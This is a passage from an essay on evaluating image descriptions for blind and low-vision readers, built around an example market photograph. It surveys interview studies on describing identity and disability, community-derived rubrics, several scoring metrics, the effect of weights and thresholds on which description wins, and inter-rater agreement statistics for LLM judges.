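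Kapur and Kreiss used ratings from that project in *Reference-based metrics are biased against blind and low-vision users' image description preferences* (2024). Scores that compare a description with reference descriptions correlated strongly with sighted people's ratings but not with those of blind and low-vision people. Description length, the image's context and the number of references all seemed to affect the result. A missing correlation can also come from few or noisy ratings, so this is weaker evidence than a clear negative correlation would be.

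The finding is now mostly of historical interest, but an LLM judge that researchers have checked only against sighted raters could easily have the same fault. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) also concludes that the field urgently needs metrics centred on blind and low-vision readers.

### When appearance matters

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use screen readers and also belong to at least one other group that describers often misrepresent. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, 11 were non-binary or transgender, and three belonged to both groups. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong. Thirteen said this had affected them badly, including nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants.

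They wanted to know what other people looked like much more often than they described their own looks. Four situations came up repeatedly:

- **Conversations about identity** (19 participants). A Black DeafBlind man disagreed with an activist online, who told him he was talking like a typical man to a woman. He hadn't known that she was a woman.
- **Representation in the media** (12 or 13; the paper gives both figures). One participant distrusted hair products unless the people advertising them had hair like hers.
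- **Reading a room** (also 12 or 13). An Indian woman learned only from a chance remark that a coworker was Black, and thought they might have talked about race and pay much earlier.
- **Looking for a particular perspective** (10). One woman had to search through blogs and websites to find out whether a business had a Black owner.

They described their own photos differently. Of the 21 who regularly posted photos with descriptions, 20 described what they were doing and 17 mentioned things like white canes and guide dogs. Only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities, though not every time. Most assumed their friends already knew. But many of the others said they would include these details if they were speaking publicly about their identity. A criterion such as "mentions the person's skin tone" would therefore suit a conference speaker's portrait but not a family album.

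Several participants also objected to describing appearance in every image. A sighted viewer may notice someone's skin colour and move on, but a description that always mentions it makes the reader think about it every time. This is close to Whiteley's complaint about giving one trait too much attention. Others worried that minoritised people would be pressured to disclose more about themselves than they wanted.

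### Appearance words and identity labels

Participants wanted a describer who knows how someone identifies to use that person's own words. If the describer can't find out, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete visual details to identity labels: skin tone instead of race, clothes and hair instead of gender, and a cane or wheelchair instead of disability.

Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. Since they know how this person identifies, they can write "a Black, disabled, non-binary person". A describer who doesn't know this could write "a person with darker skin" and still mention the cane. The name "Leila" might be enough for friends.

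The preference fits the distinction between visible facts and guesses, but participants had other reasons for caution too. Labels can carry a lot of personal history. One participant was proud to be blind and autistic but would gladly accept a cure for their chronic illnesses, so they talked about each condition differently, in ways a describer could not infer from a photograph.

Appearance words also have problems. "Medium skin tone" means little to a reader who has never perceived colour. Some participants feared that sorting people into light and dark would reinforce colourism, which is prejudice based on skin shade. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted describers to infer their gender correctly, because that would affirm who they are. Two participants thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should share it.

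That last objection is partly right. If a description lists a person's hair, clothes and jewellery but gives no gender, many readers will guess one anyway, with less evidence than the describer had. But the list does let them see what their guess is based on. A rubric could accept "woman" when the surrounding text confirms it and otherwise favour visible details, though this will sometimes sound stilted in casual descriptions.

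Participants disagreed more about whether AI should describe such traits at all. Six wanted companies to release the feature and improve it over time, nine wanted companies to deal with bias first, and ten doubted that it was appropriate. Some had tried Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that guessed people's age and gender. It described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Bennett and colleagues recommended that AI help human describers choose their words instead of describing people itself.

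The debate has changed since 2021, because people now routinely ask general-purpose models to describe photographs. But 24 participants also wanted people to control how AI describes them, and a more accurate model doesn't give them that control. The researchers recruited through activist networks, so these participants were probably more comfortable talking about identity than most screen reader users. They agreed almost unanimously on appearance words, but people in other groups or countries may not.

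### Describing people who don't exist

Fictional people can't be asked how they want to be described. In *That's in the eye of the beholder*, Edwards, Polster and colleagues (2021) worked on descriptions of fictional people drawn for Google to help its designers keep a wider range of users in mind. Over nine focus groups and nineteen interviews, 25 disabled participants helped write and revise descriptions of nine drawings. Six showed a visible disability or an assistive device, such as a white cane, a prosthetic hand or an electric wheelchair. The other three showed neither, which let participants discuss invisible disabilities.

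Participants thought a description should put disability first only when the image's purpose and audience call for it. Their other preferences were personal and sometimes conflicted. Of the sixteen who described themselves for the study, only three mentioned a disability, and the others often left it out because of the stigma. Many preferred naming an assistive device to labeling the disability, as Bennett and colleagues' participants did, and most preferred a description to state skin tone rather than an assumed race.

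Participants were also torn about how much detail to include. Short descriptions save screen reader users time, but longer ones could teach non-disabled designers something about disability. The extra detail has to be relevant, though. Edwards gives the example of a draft about a wheelchair user carrying groceries that said too much about the groceries. Some participants questioned whether a description should only translate what sighted people see, and wanted room for non-visual information.

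Edwards and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating three layers of interpretation. The artist decides how to draw a disabled person, the describer decides what the drawing shows, and the reader decides what the description means. Bias can enter at each layer. In the market photograph, the photographer takes the artist's place. A tight shot of the wheels would lead almost any describer to focus on the wheelchair, and under a rubric that covered only the text, the describer would lose marks for the photographer's choice.

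One rater may read "wheelchair user" as a plain fact, while another may feel that it reduces the person to a diagnosis. If the rubric only asks whether a description is respectful, the score will reflect both the description's wording and the rater's own associations. Those associations matter much less if the rubric asks whether the description mentions what the person is doing.

### Turning participants' knowledge into criteria

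Someone has to convert the opinions people give in interviews into items that a rater can score. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this. Its rubrics are for scoring AI-generated pictures of objects, so the study offers a method but no results about image descriptions.

They worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group considered two objects of its own. The UK group had the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille. The procedure went like this:

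1. In hour-long online workshops, participants considered a mixture of generated images and real photographs, 10 for each assistive device and 16 for each Indian object. Blind and low-vision participants could use alt text.
2. For each image, they said whether it could represent the object to the general public, and why.
3. They then listed the most important criteria for a good depiction.
4. The researchers separated visible features ("the cane has white sections") from the reasons behind them ("a blind person has to be able to use it").
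5. They dropped features that participants disagreed about or considered less essential.
6. They turned the remaining 5 to 10 features per object into yes/no criteria, grouped by the reasons. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

The guide cane has seven criteria. Five cover features it needs to work as a cane, such as a straight handle and a tip at the bottom. The other two rule out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes, because participants were disappointed when a generated "guide cane" was an object used mainly by sighted people.

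When the researchers applied the finished rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the majority view among participants for over 80% of the images. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test because they had used the same judgments to develop the rubrics. Participants had also disagreed about a third of the images, so no single rubric could have satisfied everyone.

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object. Here are some of the differences:

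| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | Rubric from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Has a screen or display for visual feedback | Must not look like a laptop or calculator with a screen |
| Braille notetaker | Shows rows of raised dots | Dots form cells two columns wide and three or four rows high |
| Guide cane | Has a red band near the bottom | No rule, because participants disagreed about red tape |
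| Mridangam (a drum) | Doesn't mention the black membrane | Both heads have a black circular membrane |
| Kasavu saree | Cotton or silk | Cotton |

The first row shows the most serious problem. GPT-4o required a feature that is no use to a blind person, so an image could lose points for showing the device correctly. A red band on a cane often signals that its user is deafblind, so requiring one would be wrong for most canes. The saree rubrics, however, were nearly the same. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably get more of the facts right.

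More factual knowledge wouldn't tell us how people want to be portrayed. Notetaking devices for blind people have either a standard or a braille keyboard. The blind participants preferred images with braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and fit their campaigns for public investment in accessible technology. But the finished rubric accepts both kinds, so this preference doesn't affect the score.

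Written criteria can also lose what workshop participants meant. The saree rubric forbids "heavy embellishments", by which participants meant extra decoration on the body of the saree. A colleague who hadn't run the workshops thought it ruled out all embellishment, including the patterned gold border that participants had accepted.

The same steps could work for descriptions. Wheelchair users might read several descriptions of the market photograph, say which ones a newspaper could print, and explain why. If they rejected the description that mentions only the wheelchair because it leaves out the tulips, the criterion might be "If the description mentions the wheelchair, it also includes what the woman is doing."

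The fifth step, dropping contested features, would cause trouble for image descriptions, though it does little harm when the dispute is about red tape. Edwards and colleagues' participants disagreed about how to describe disability, and a rubric that left out everything they disagreed about could omit the most important questions. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the points of agreement can reproduce the dominant view within a group. An alternative is to keep each contested criterion, score it separately and report how many participants supported it.

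### One standard or many

Supporters of a single shared standard can argue that it makes scores comparable. If one model scores 80% on one team's rubric and another model scores 60% on a different team's, nobody can tell whether the models or the rubrics made the difference. A developer could also quote whichever rubric flattered its model. Local criteria often come from very few people, and eight participants can't speak for all of Kerala. Johnson and colleagues accept that workshops like theirs can't cover the thousands of communities that a general-purpose model serves. And when a model receives only a photograph and "Describe this image in detail", nothing in the input indicates which community's criteria to follow.

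Readers also agree on quite a lot. In both interview studies, people with different disabilities, races and genders preferred visible details to assumed labels. A general metric can reflect some of what readers need. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) retrained CLIP to give higher scores to text that can replace an image than to text that accompanies one. The new scores correlated with blind and low-vision people's judgments.

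The best argument for local criteria is that a shared standard still reflects somebody's preferences. Researchers found that sighted people's ratings, which had seemed to measure general quality, differed from blind people's. Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and found that the details they wanted depended on where they came across an image and what they wanted to find out, so no fixed list of details could suit them in every situation.

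A made-up example shows what averaging does. Suppose one description of the market photograph mentions the wheelchair and another leaves it out. Readers of an article about disabled traders rate them 5 and 2 out of 5. Readers of an article about tulip prices rate them 3 and 4. If $w$ is the share of raters who read the first article, the average scores are

$$\text{with wheelchair}=5w+3(1-w)=3+2w,$$

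$$\text{without}=2w+4(1-w)=4-2w.$$

The description that mentions the wheelchair wins only if more than a quarter of the raters read the article about disabled traders. Because the descriptions stay the same, whoever chose the mix of raters also decided which description won, perhaps without realising it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because models can still be compared when the criteria vary by purpose. Every model has to describe the same images for the same stated purpose, and raters have to apply the same criteria to all the descriptions written for that purpose. A news article and a shopping page can then have different criteria and separate scores. This gives up the single overall score, but that score depended on an arbitrary mix of readers. When a request gives no context, the rubric still needs a default, and preferring visible details to assumed labels is a reasonable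 one.

The effort required remains a real objection, since Johnson and colleagues needed 27 participants and several months of workshops to cover six objects. They suggest an easier first step, in which a model drafts the criteria and a few community members check them. If the members find little to correct, as might have happened with the saree, the draft may be enough. If they find errors such as a requirement that a braille notetaker have a screen, the workshops are needed.

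## Turning the three qualities into scores

A team that agrees descriptions should be detailed, avoid guesses and not reduce anyone to a single trait still has to decide what its raters will record. Raters could give each description one overall score, score each quality separately, answer yes-or-no questions about the particular image, or choose the better of two descriptions. Each method discards different information, and the choice of method can change how the descriptions rank.

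### One overall score

A single scale, such as 1 to 10 for "quality", is the quickest to use. It measures how much a rater likes a description overall, but each rater has to decide how many missing details are as bad as one guess. Two raters might both give the guessing description a 6, one because it invents a marriage and the other because it leaves out the apron and the bucket. A developer who saw only the scores wouldn't know what to fix.

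Asking for two scores instead of one helps a little. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to show that their method made descriptions more accurate without making them less detailed. Following earlier work, they gave GPT-4V an image with two descriptions and told it to score each from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for "detailedness". Accuracy meant consistency with the image, and detailedness meant richness in necessary details. Hallucinated details didn't count towards detailedness, which is sensible because a model could otherwise raise that score by making things up.

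But the instructions don't define a 4 or a 7. In the paper's worked example, two models describe the Mona Lisa. One names the painting but says she wears a black veil over her face, and GPT-4V gave it 9 for accuracy. The other mentions a brown veil with an intricate design, rich clothing and a face in profile, and got a 4. The order seems right, but the sizes of the deductions are arbitrary. Two errors about the veil lowered the first score by one point, while three errors lowered the second by six. GPT-4V also scored both descriptions together, so either score might have been different if the description had been paired with another one.

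Three years later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same instructions, word for word, in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*. In their case studies, they highlighted clear errors in red and "over-inferences" in blue. For a picture of two people playing with a ball, every method except theirs produced a description that assumed a man and a woman, although Zhang and colleagues thought the image didn't establish either person's gender. The prompt has no score for such assumptions, so a judge following it could either call the guess inconsistent with the image or ignore it. The prompt has no score for reductive language either, so the wheelchair-only description could get 10 for accuracy and the same low score for detail as any other short text.

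### Separate scales with anchors

Anchors make the numbers less arbitrary. *VELA* has three scales, each from 1 to 5, and defines every score in words. Fluency covers grammar and naturalness. The other two scales are closer to the concerns here, and their anchors say roughly this:

| Score | Descriptiveness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All observed objects and relationships, with context | No errors |
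| 4 | Most objects and relationships, with minor omissions | Minor inaccuracies |
| 3 | Key objects, but little about relationships or attributes | Significant inaccuracies, though parts are correct |
| 2 | A few objects | Numerous inaccuracies |
| 1 | Little or nothing | Unrelated to the image |

Ten models described 7,805 images, and 1,020 crowdworkers made 32,246 judgments of the descriptions, with at least three people rating each one. When scoring descriptiveness, the raters also saw a copy of the image in which software had coloured in each object. This is a good way to help people notice what a description leaves out.

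The paper then trains a metric, also called VELA, to predict the ratings. A small language model processes the description together with a human reference and the anchors. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, compares the description with the image. A final layer, trained on the human ratings, combines the two results into three scores. The language model doesn't have to write an answer, so scoring takes about a quarter of a second, compared with about two seconds for GPT-4o.

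The next table gives correlations with the crowd's average ratings on the paper's two test sets. The values are Kendall's τ multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

| Scorer | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELA | 56.4 / 54.0 | 40.0 / 52.3 | 57.4 / 39.0 |
| GPT-4o without a reference | 54.1 / 43.6 | 36.8 / 37.3 | 20.9 / 25.2 |
| GPT-4o with a reference | 47.0 / 46.9 | 26.2 / 30.4 | 35.4 / 25.1 |
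| One person (average of three) | 56.1 / 48.9 | 46.6 / 52.6 | 24.5 / 24.4 |

The paper calls VELA's performance "superhuman", but only in the sense that VELA, after training on thousands of the crowd's ratings, predicts the crowd's average better than one person does on descriptiveness and fluency. On relevance, people did better in the first test set. In the second, the result depends on which figure for human performance one uses, since the paper gives 50.6 in its text and 52.6 elsewhere.

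VELA also depends on good references. The paper examines 25 cases in which VELA's score differed from the human score by at least one point on the five-point scale, and attributes 12 of them to references that lacked detail or accuracy.

These scales separate detail from errors, but they wouldn't distinguish between the faults in the market descriptions. The bare description and the wheelchair-only one would both get 1 or 2 for descriptiveness and 5 for everything else. The guessing description is harder to score because the relevance anchors depend on the number of inaccuracies, and each rater would have to decide whether an unsupported guess is one. VELA instructs raters to score descriptiveness regardless of relevance, so "husband" and "for years" might even raise that score.

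More elaborate anchors don't necessarily help an LLM judge. Ananthram and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 score descriptions of artworks from 0 to 5 for mistakes, omissions and overall quality, using a prompt that explained each score in only a few words. They also tried a longer prompt with a detailed rubric for each score, and it did worse. They give no figures and don't print the longer rubric, so the reason is unclear. General wording such as "most objects" may give the judge more to read without adding any information about the image. The finding is a good reason to test a short prompt before writing a long one, but it provides little evidence about rubrics that list specific facts to check.

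### Yes-or-no criteria for each image

Wei and colleagues put those specific facts in the rubric. Their procedure for *PerceptionRubrics* has five steps:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 each describe an image, then compare and rewrite the descriptions for up to two rounds.
2. If the models can't agree on the best description, the researchers drop the image. Otherwise, people check the text, which averages 770 words.
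3. Gemini 3 Pro picks out about four essential facts per image, which the paper calls Must-Right criteria.
4. Gemini 3 Pro also looks for mistakes in other models' descriptions of the image and turns them into about six Easy-Wrong criteria.
5. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the description being scored and marks each criterion true or false.

The essential facts for natural scenes are deliberately general. A description has to mention a car or a dog, but it doesn't have to say that the car is a Tesla Model 3 or that the dog is a golden retriever. The other criteria are stricter. In the paper's example of a black cat on a white refrigerator, one criterion requires the description to say that the refrigerator is white, and another forbids any mention of a dog.

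Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for interpretation than a five-point scale, and a failed criterion shows what went wrong. But they catch a guess only if somebody anticipated it and worded the criterion broadly enough. If a criterion forbids only calling the man the woman's husband, a description that calls him her brother would pass. "States no relationship between the woman and the man" would catch both. The fourth step could find common guesses, because it starts from what models actually wrote. However, its instructions limit it to errors of perception, such as a wrong colour or count, so a guessed marriage might not qualify.

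Dropping images on which the models disagree may make this worse. Unwarranted assumptions seem most likely when a picture supports several readings, and three models presumably disagree most often about such pictures. The human checkers also favored certainty by deleting vague text about blurry regions. The finished benchmark is therefore a better test of whether models identify clear things correctly than of whether they avoid guessing about unclear ones.

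Wei and colleagues checked their scores against human opinion using Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between models' answers. The scores and the leaderboard ranked five models in the same order, which is unlikely to be luck because only one of the 120 possible orders matches. But the five models' scores range from 13% for GPT-4o to 61% for GPT-5.4, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the benchmark can rank models that are close together.

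They also report that longer descriptions don't score much better. The correlation between length and score was −0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. Each figure compares one model's descriptions of different images, and a crowded image tends to need a longer description and gives the model more chances to fail. A stronger test would compare short and long descriptions of the same image.

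### Using a reference as the rubric

Writing criteria for every image takes work. Ananthram and colleagues instead derive them automatically from a reference description. Their metric, PoSh, compares a model's text with the reference in three steps:

1. Parsing software turns both texts into scene graphs of objects, attributes and relations, and works out which words refer to the same thing.
2. For each part of one graph, the program asks a language model, Qwen3-14B, how clearly the other text mentions it, from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit).
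3. The program averages the answers in each direction.

If $G$ is the set of parts in the model's text, $R$ is the set of parts in the reference, and $\Psi(c,t)$ is the score for how clearly text $t$ mentions part $c$, the two averages are

$$\text{Mistakes}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{c\in G}\Psi(c,\text{reference}),\qquad \text{Omissions}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{c\in R}\Psi(c,\text{model's text}).$$

Despite the names, higher is better for both. They correspond to precision and recall.

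The second step tracks who is doing what. In a painting from one of the paper's examples, a man to the right of the central figure is pouring water, but a model wrote that the central figure was pouring it. BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE all scored that model's text higher than a better one. PoSh first looks for a phrase that picks out one person, such as "woman in white", then checks how the other text describes her.

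Like SPICE, PoSh doesn't use the image. If the reference were the full description of the market photograph, with all ten facts, the wheelchair-only text would lose points for "large rear wheels" just as the guessing one would for "husband", because the reference mentions neither. Ananthram and colleagues list this among the sources of PoSh's errors. Another is that PoSh penalizes interpretive language too little, so it might not mark down "cheerful".

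To validate the metric, 24 art history students judged four models' descriptions of 100 artworks. Half marked the exact phrases that were wrong in the model's text or missing from it, which took about 18 minutes per description. The other half compared descriptions in pairs, which took about five minutes per pair. Their agreement on the pairs was moderate, between 0.41 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

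Before looking for omissions, students had to correct the model's mistakes in their heads. If a model calls a woman a man, the student should record one mistake and not also record that the text omits a woman. This rule would improve almost any rubric. Without it, a specific error lowers the score twice as much as a vague phrase such as "a figure", which would encourage models to be vague.

The table shows how well several scores correlated with the students' comparisons (Spearman's ρ).

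| Scorer | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o with image and reference | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 with image and reference | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

PoSh is clearly best at detecting omissions, presumably because it checks every item in the reference. GPT-5 is better at detecting mistakes when it can see the image, and the two tie overall. PoSh also runs on open models, so other researchers can reproduce its scores exactly.

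PoSh is much worse at locating errors. On a measure where random marking scores about 0.50, it scored 0.68 for finding omitted phrases and only 0.58 for finding mistaken ones. A developer could reasonably use it to learn that a model makes too many mistakes, but should check by hand which phrases are wrong.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Many people find it easier to say which of two descriptions is better than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. Ananthram and colleagues chose pairwise comparison partly because people use rating scales inconsistently, especially with long texts. Their students judged how large the difference was, from "much better" to "equal", separately for mistakes, omissions and overall quality.

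Choosing between descriptions ranks them but doesn't show how good they are. If raters prefer the bare description to the wheelchair-only one, both may still be too poor to publish. The choice also doesn't show why raters made it, and one common reason is length. Ananthram and colleagues tested several scores on CapArena, a collection of human choices between descriptions of web images. Picking the longer text matched people's choices 58.7% of the time, while PoSh, which uses parsing and questions, matched them 59.2% of the time. On the artworks, length alone matched only 38.0%. The web images were much simpler, and the art students had an expert reference in front of them, which may have made padding easier to spot.

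A rater's choices can also form a cycle. Suppose description X scores 3, 2 and 1 on the three qualities, Y scores 1, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 1 and 3. A rater who always picks the description that is better on more qualities will choose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, so there is no best description even though the rater is consistent.

### A rubric for all three qualities

None of the rubrics described so far covers detail, unwarranted assumptions and reductive language together. The rubric below, assembled for illustration, covers all three. Nobody has tested it, and its cut-offs are arbitrary.

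Before scoring, raters agree on a list of the facts that matter in the image. They split each description into statements. Each unsupported statement counts as 1, or ½ if it is hedged. For reductive language, they apply the crossing-out test to the most prominent trait.

| Score | Detail: listed facts covered | Assumptions: unsupported statements | Reductive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% or more | None | No trait gets more attention than it needs |
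| 4 | 60–79% | ½ | One trait comes first or stands in for the person, but the rest reads well without it |
| 3 | 40–59% | 1 or 1½ | One trait takes up about half of the text |
| 2 | 20–39% | 2 or 2½ | One trait takes up most of the text |
| 1 | Under 20% | 3 or more | Almost nothing remains without the trait |

Hallucinations need a separate count. With the ten facts listed earlier for the market photograph, the scores come out like this:

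| Description | Detail | Assumptions | Reductive language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 2 (two facts) | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Guessing | 3 (five facts) | 1 (mood, years at the stall, marriage, watchfulness) | 5 | 3.00 |
| Wheelchair-only | 1 (one fact) | 5 | 1 ("someone sits") | 2.33 |
| Full | 5 (ten facts) | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

Unlike the older metrics, the three separate scores give each faulty description its own pattern. Some of the scores are debatable. A rater who doesn't accept "florist" as a reasonable inference would count five guesses instead of four, though the score would still be 1. Another rater might give the description containing those guesses a 4 for reductive language, because it shows a disabled woman being watched over by her husband.

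The averages are less satisfactory because they favor descriptions with little content. Two of the three scales measure faults, and a very short text has little room for them. "A woman at a market stall" averages 4 out of 5, which is high for such a brief description. A blank description would score 1, 5 and 5, for an average of 3.67.

### How weights decide the winner

Two more invented descriptions of the same photograph show how much depends on the average:

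- A: "A wheelchair user puts tulips into a bucket."
- B: "A wheelchair user in a green apron, a woman who has run this market stall for years, puts yellow tulips into a metal bucket while her husband stands behind her in a blue jacket."

Description A covers three facts and contains no guesses, so it gets 2 for detail and 5 for assumptions. Description B covers all ten facts but contains two guesses, so it gets 5 for detail and 2 for assumptions. Both mention the wheelchair first and would read well without it, so each gets 4 for reductive language.

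With scores $d$, $a$ and $r$ for detail, assumptions and reductive language, and a weight $w$ for each, the weighted average is

$$\frac{w_d d+w_a a+w_r r}{w_d+w_a+w_r}.$$

| Weights | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3.67 | 3.67 | Tie |
| Detail counts double | 3.25 | 4.00 | B |
| Assumptions count double | 4.00 | 3.25 | A |
| Reductive language counts double | 3.75 | 3.75 | Tie |

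B's lead over A is

$$\frac{3(w_d-w_a)}{w_d+w_a+w_r},$$

so B wins whenever detail has even slightly more weight than assumptions. No further reading of the two descriptions could settle which is better overall, because the answer depends on what the description is for. Someone searching a photo collection might accept a wrong guess about a marriage in exchange for the apron and the jacket. A newspaper publishing the photograph probably wouldn't.

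Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the anchors also affect how much each error counts. Suppose the assumptions scale took off one point for every two guesses. B would then get 4 for assumptions and average 4.33, ahead of A's 3.67, although the weights would still be equal. A team should therefore fix both the anchors and the weights before it sees any model's results. Otherwise, it will almost certainly know which choice favours which model. It should also publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights.

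### Minimum thresholds

An average lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Sometimes nothing should make up for a low score. For example, a blank description shouldn't get 3.67 for its lack of stereotypes. A team could instead require at least 3 on every quality and average the scores only for descriptions that pass. Of these texts, only the full description would pass. The bare, guessing, wheelchair-only and blank descriptions would fail, as would A and B.

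Wei and colleagues apply a very strict threshold, giving zero to any description that misses an essential fact. Otherwise, the score is the share of the remaining criteria that the description meets. The table compares this with a simple average over all the criteria, calculated here from the paper's published pass rates.

| Model | Essential criteria met | Images with all essential criteria met | Score with threshold | Simple average |
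|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 13% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 84% | 69% | 87% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores less than twice as high as GPT-4o on the simple average, but more than five times as high with the threshold. Wei and colleagues defend the harsher score by arguing that people judge serious errors just as harshly. One wrong digit in a financial table can make an otherwise good description useless. That seems right for tables but less obvious for a street scene, where a reader can still learn a lot from a description that leaves out one important object.

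Thresholds of this kind also depend heavily on the number of criteria. If a model meets each essential criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them for

$$0.9^4\approx 66\%$$

of images with four criteria, but for only 35% of images with ten. Adding criteria lowers the score even if the descriptions stay the same. A score close to the threshold is fragile too, because a rater who is one point stricter can turn a pass into a fail.

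It is therefore better to keep thresholds few and low, and reserve them for faults that make a description unusable. For the market photograph, a minimum of 2 on every quality would still reject the blank text, the speculative description and the wheelchair-only one. The bare description and descriptions A and B would pass, and the choice between A and B would again depend on the weights.

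## Checking that a rubric works: human agreement and AI judges

Before using the three-quality rubric from the last section to compare models, a team would need to check that different raters give the same description the same score (reliability) and that each score measures the quality it is named after (validity).

Reliability alone is weak evidence that a rubric works. Two raters who judge "level of detail" by counting words will agree perfectly, and both will rate a padded description above a shorter one that gives more information. But a rubric still needs to be reliable, because if raters' scores differ mostly by chance, we can learn very little about a description from a single score.

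### Why 98% agreement can mean little

Suppose two raters read 1,000 descriptions and flag the ones with reductive language. Each flags 20, and 10 of these are the same.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First rater doesn't flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 980 descriptions, or 98%, but nearly all of these are descriptions that neither rater flagged. A rater who never flagged anything would also agree with the first rater 98% of the time.

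Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags something. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

By chance, both raters would flag a description with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so $p_e$ is 0.9608 and

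$$\kappa=\frac{0.98-0.9608}{1-0.9608}\approx 0.49.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The rater who never flags anything gets 0.

Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If each rater had flagged 500 descriptions, 490 of them the same, they would still disagree about 20, but kappa would be 0.96. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the fault is about equally common in both collections. Publishing the counts helps because readers can then see that, in the first example, the raters agreed on only a third of the 30 descriptions that got at least one flag.

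Rare faults also need a different sample. In a random sample of 100 descriptions, each rater would flag about two, which is too few to estimate agreement reliably. A team can add descriptions it expects to be reductive, as long as it reports doing so, because the extra cases will change kappa too.

For 1-to-5 scales, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between 1 and 5 more than one between 3 and 4.

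### The right order with the wrong scores

To check an LLM judge, researchers usually calculate a rank correlation between its scores and people's. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of descriptions. If the judge and the people put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving out ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Spearman's ρ instead compares each description's position in the two rankings. Both coefficients run from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when the rankings are identical.

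Neither correlation depends on the size of the scores. If people give five descriptions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5, both correlations are 1. But if the rubric required a score of at least 3 to pass, the judge would pass all five and people would fail two.

A correlation between average scores can also hide a judge's complete failure on one dimension. Suppose a judge matches the illustrative rubric's scores for the four market descriptions on detail and assumptions, but always gives a 5 for reductive language. The average for the wheelchair-only description rises from 2.33 to 3.67, which puts it above the guessing description. The other five pairs keep their order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

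A larger sample could make this judge look even better. If only 20 of 1,000 descriptions were reductive, the judge's averages for the other 980 would be exactly right. Even though it can't detect reductive language at all, it would put at least 96% of all pairs in the right order, for a τ of at least 0.92 if there were no ties. Separate results for each dimension would reveal the problem.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found that real judges were much better at ordering answers than at scoring them. Three vision-language models used a 1-to-5 scale to score 5,717 answers to questions about images, covering 14 kinds of task. One person had already scored each answer. In the table, a positive error means the judge was too generous.

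| Judge | Same score as the person | Within one point | Correlation | Average error | Error when the person gave 1 | Error when the person gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 32.2% | 75.1% | 0.40 | +0.38 | +1.73 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 15B | 34.2% | 76.1% | 0.30 | +0.08 | +1.98 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 70.3% | 0.46 | −0.05 | +0.89 | −0.87 |
| Always gives 4 | 31.3% | 76.4% | – | +0.57 | +3.00 | −1.00 |

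The last row shows results, calculated from the paper's counts, for a program that gives every answer a 4 without reading it. The program matches people's scores almost as often as the judges do, and comes within one point slightly more often than any of them. Unlike the program's scores, the judges' scores correlate with people's, but the first two columns don't show this. Phi-4's average error is close to zero only because it overrates bad answers and underrates excellent ones, so it would be a poor choice for catching bad descriptions.

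Kumar and colleagues then worked out how far a judge's score can be trusted, using a method called conformal prediction. They took half of the answers and learned how the probabilities that a judge assigned to the scores 1 to 5 related to the person's score. In the simplest version, the result is a range

$$[\hat{y}-\hat{q},\ \hat{y}+\hat{q}],$$

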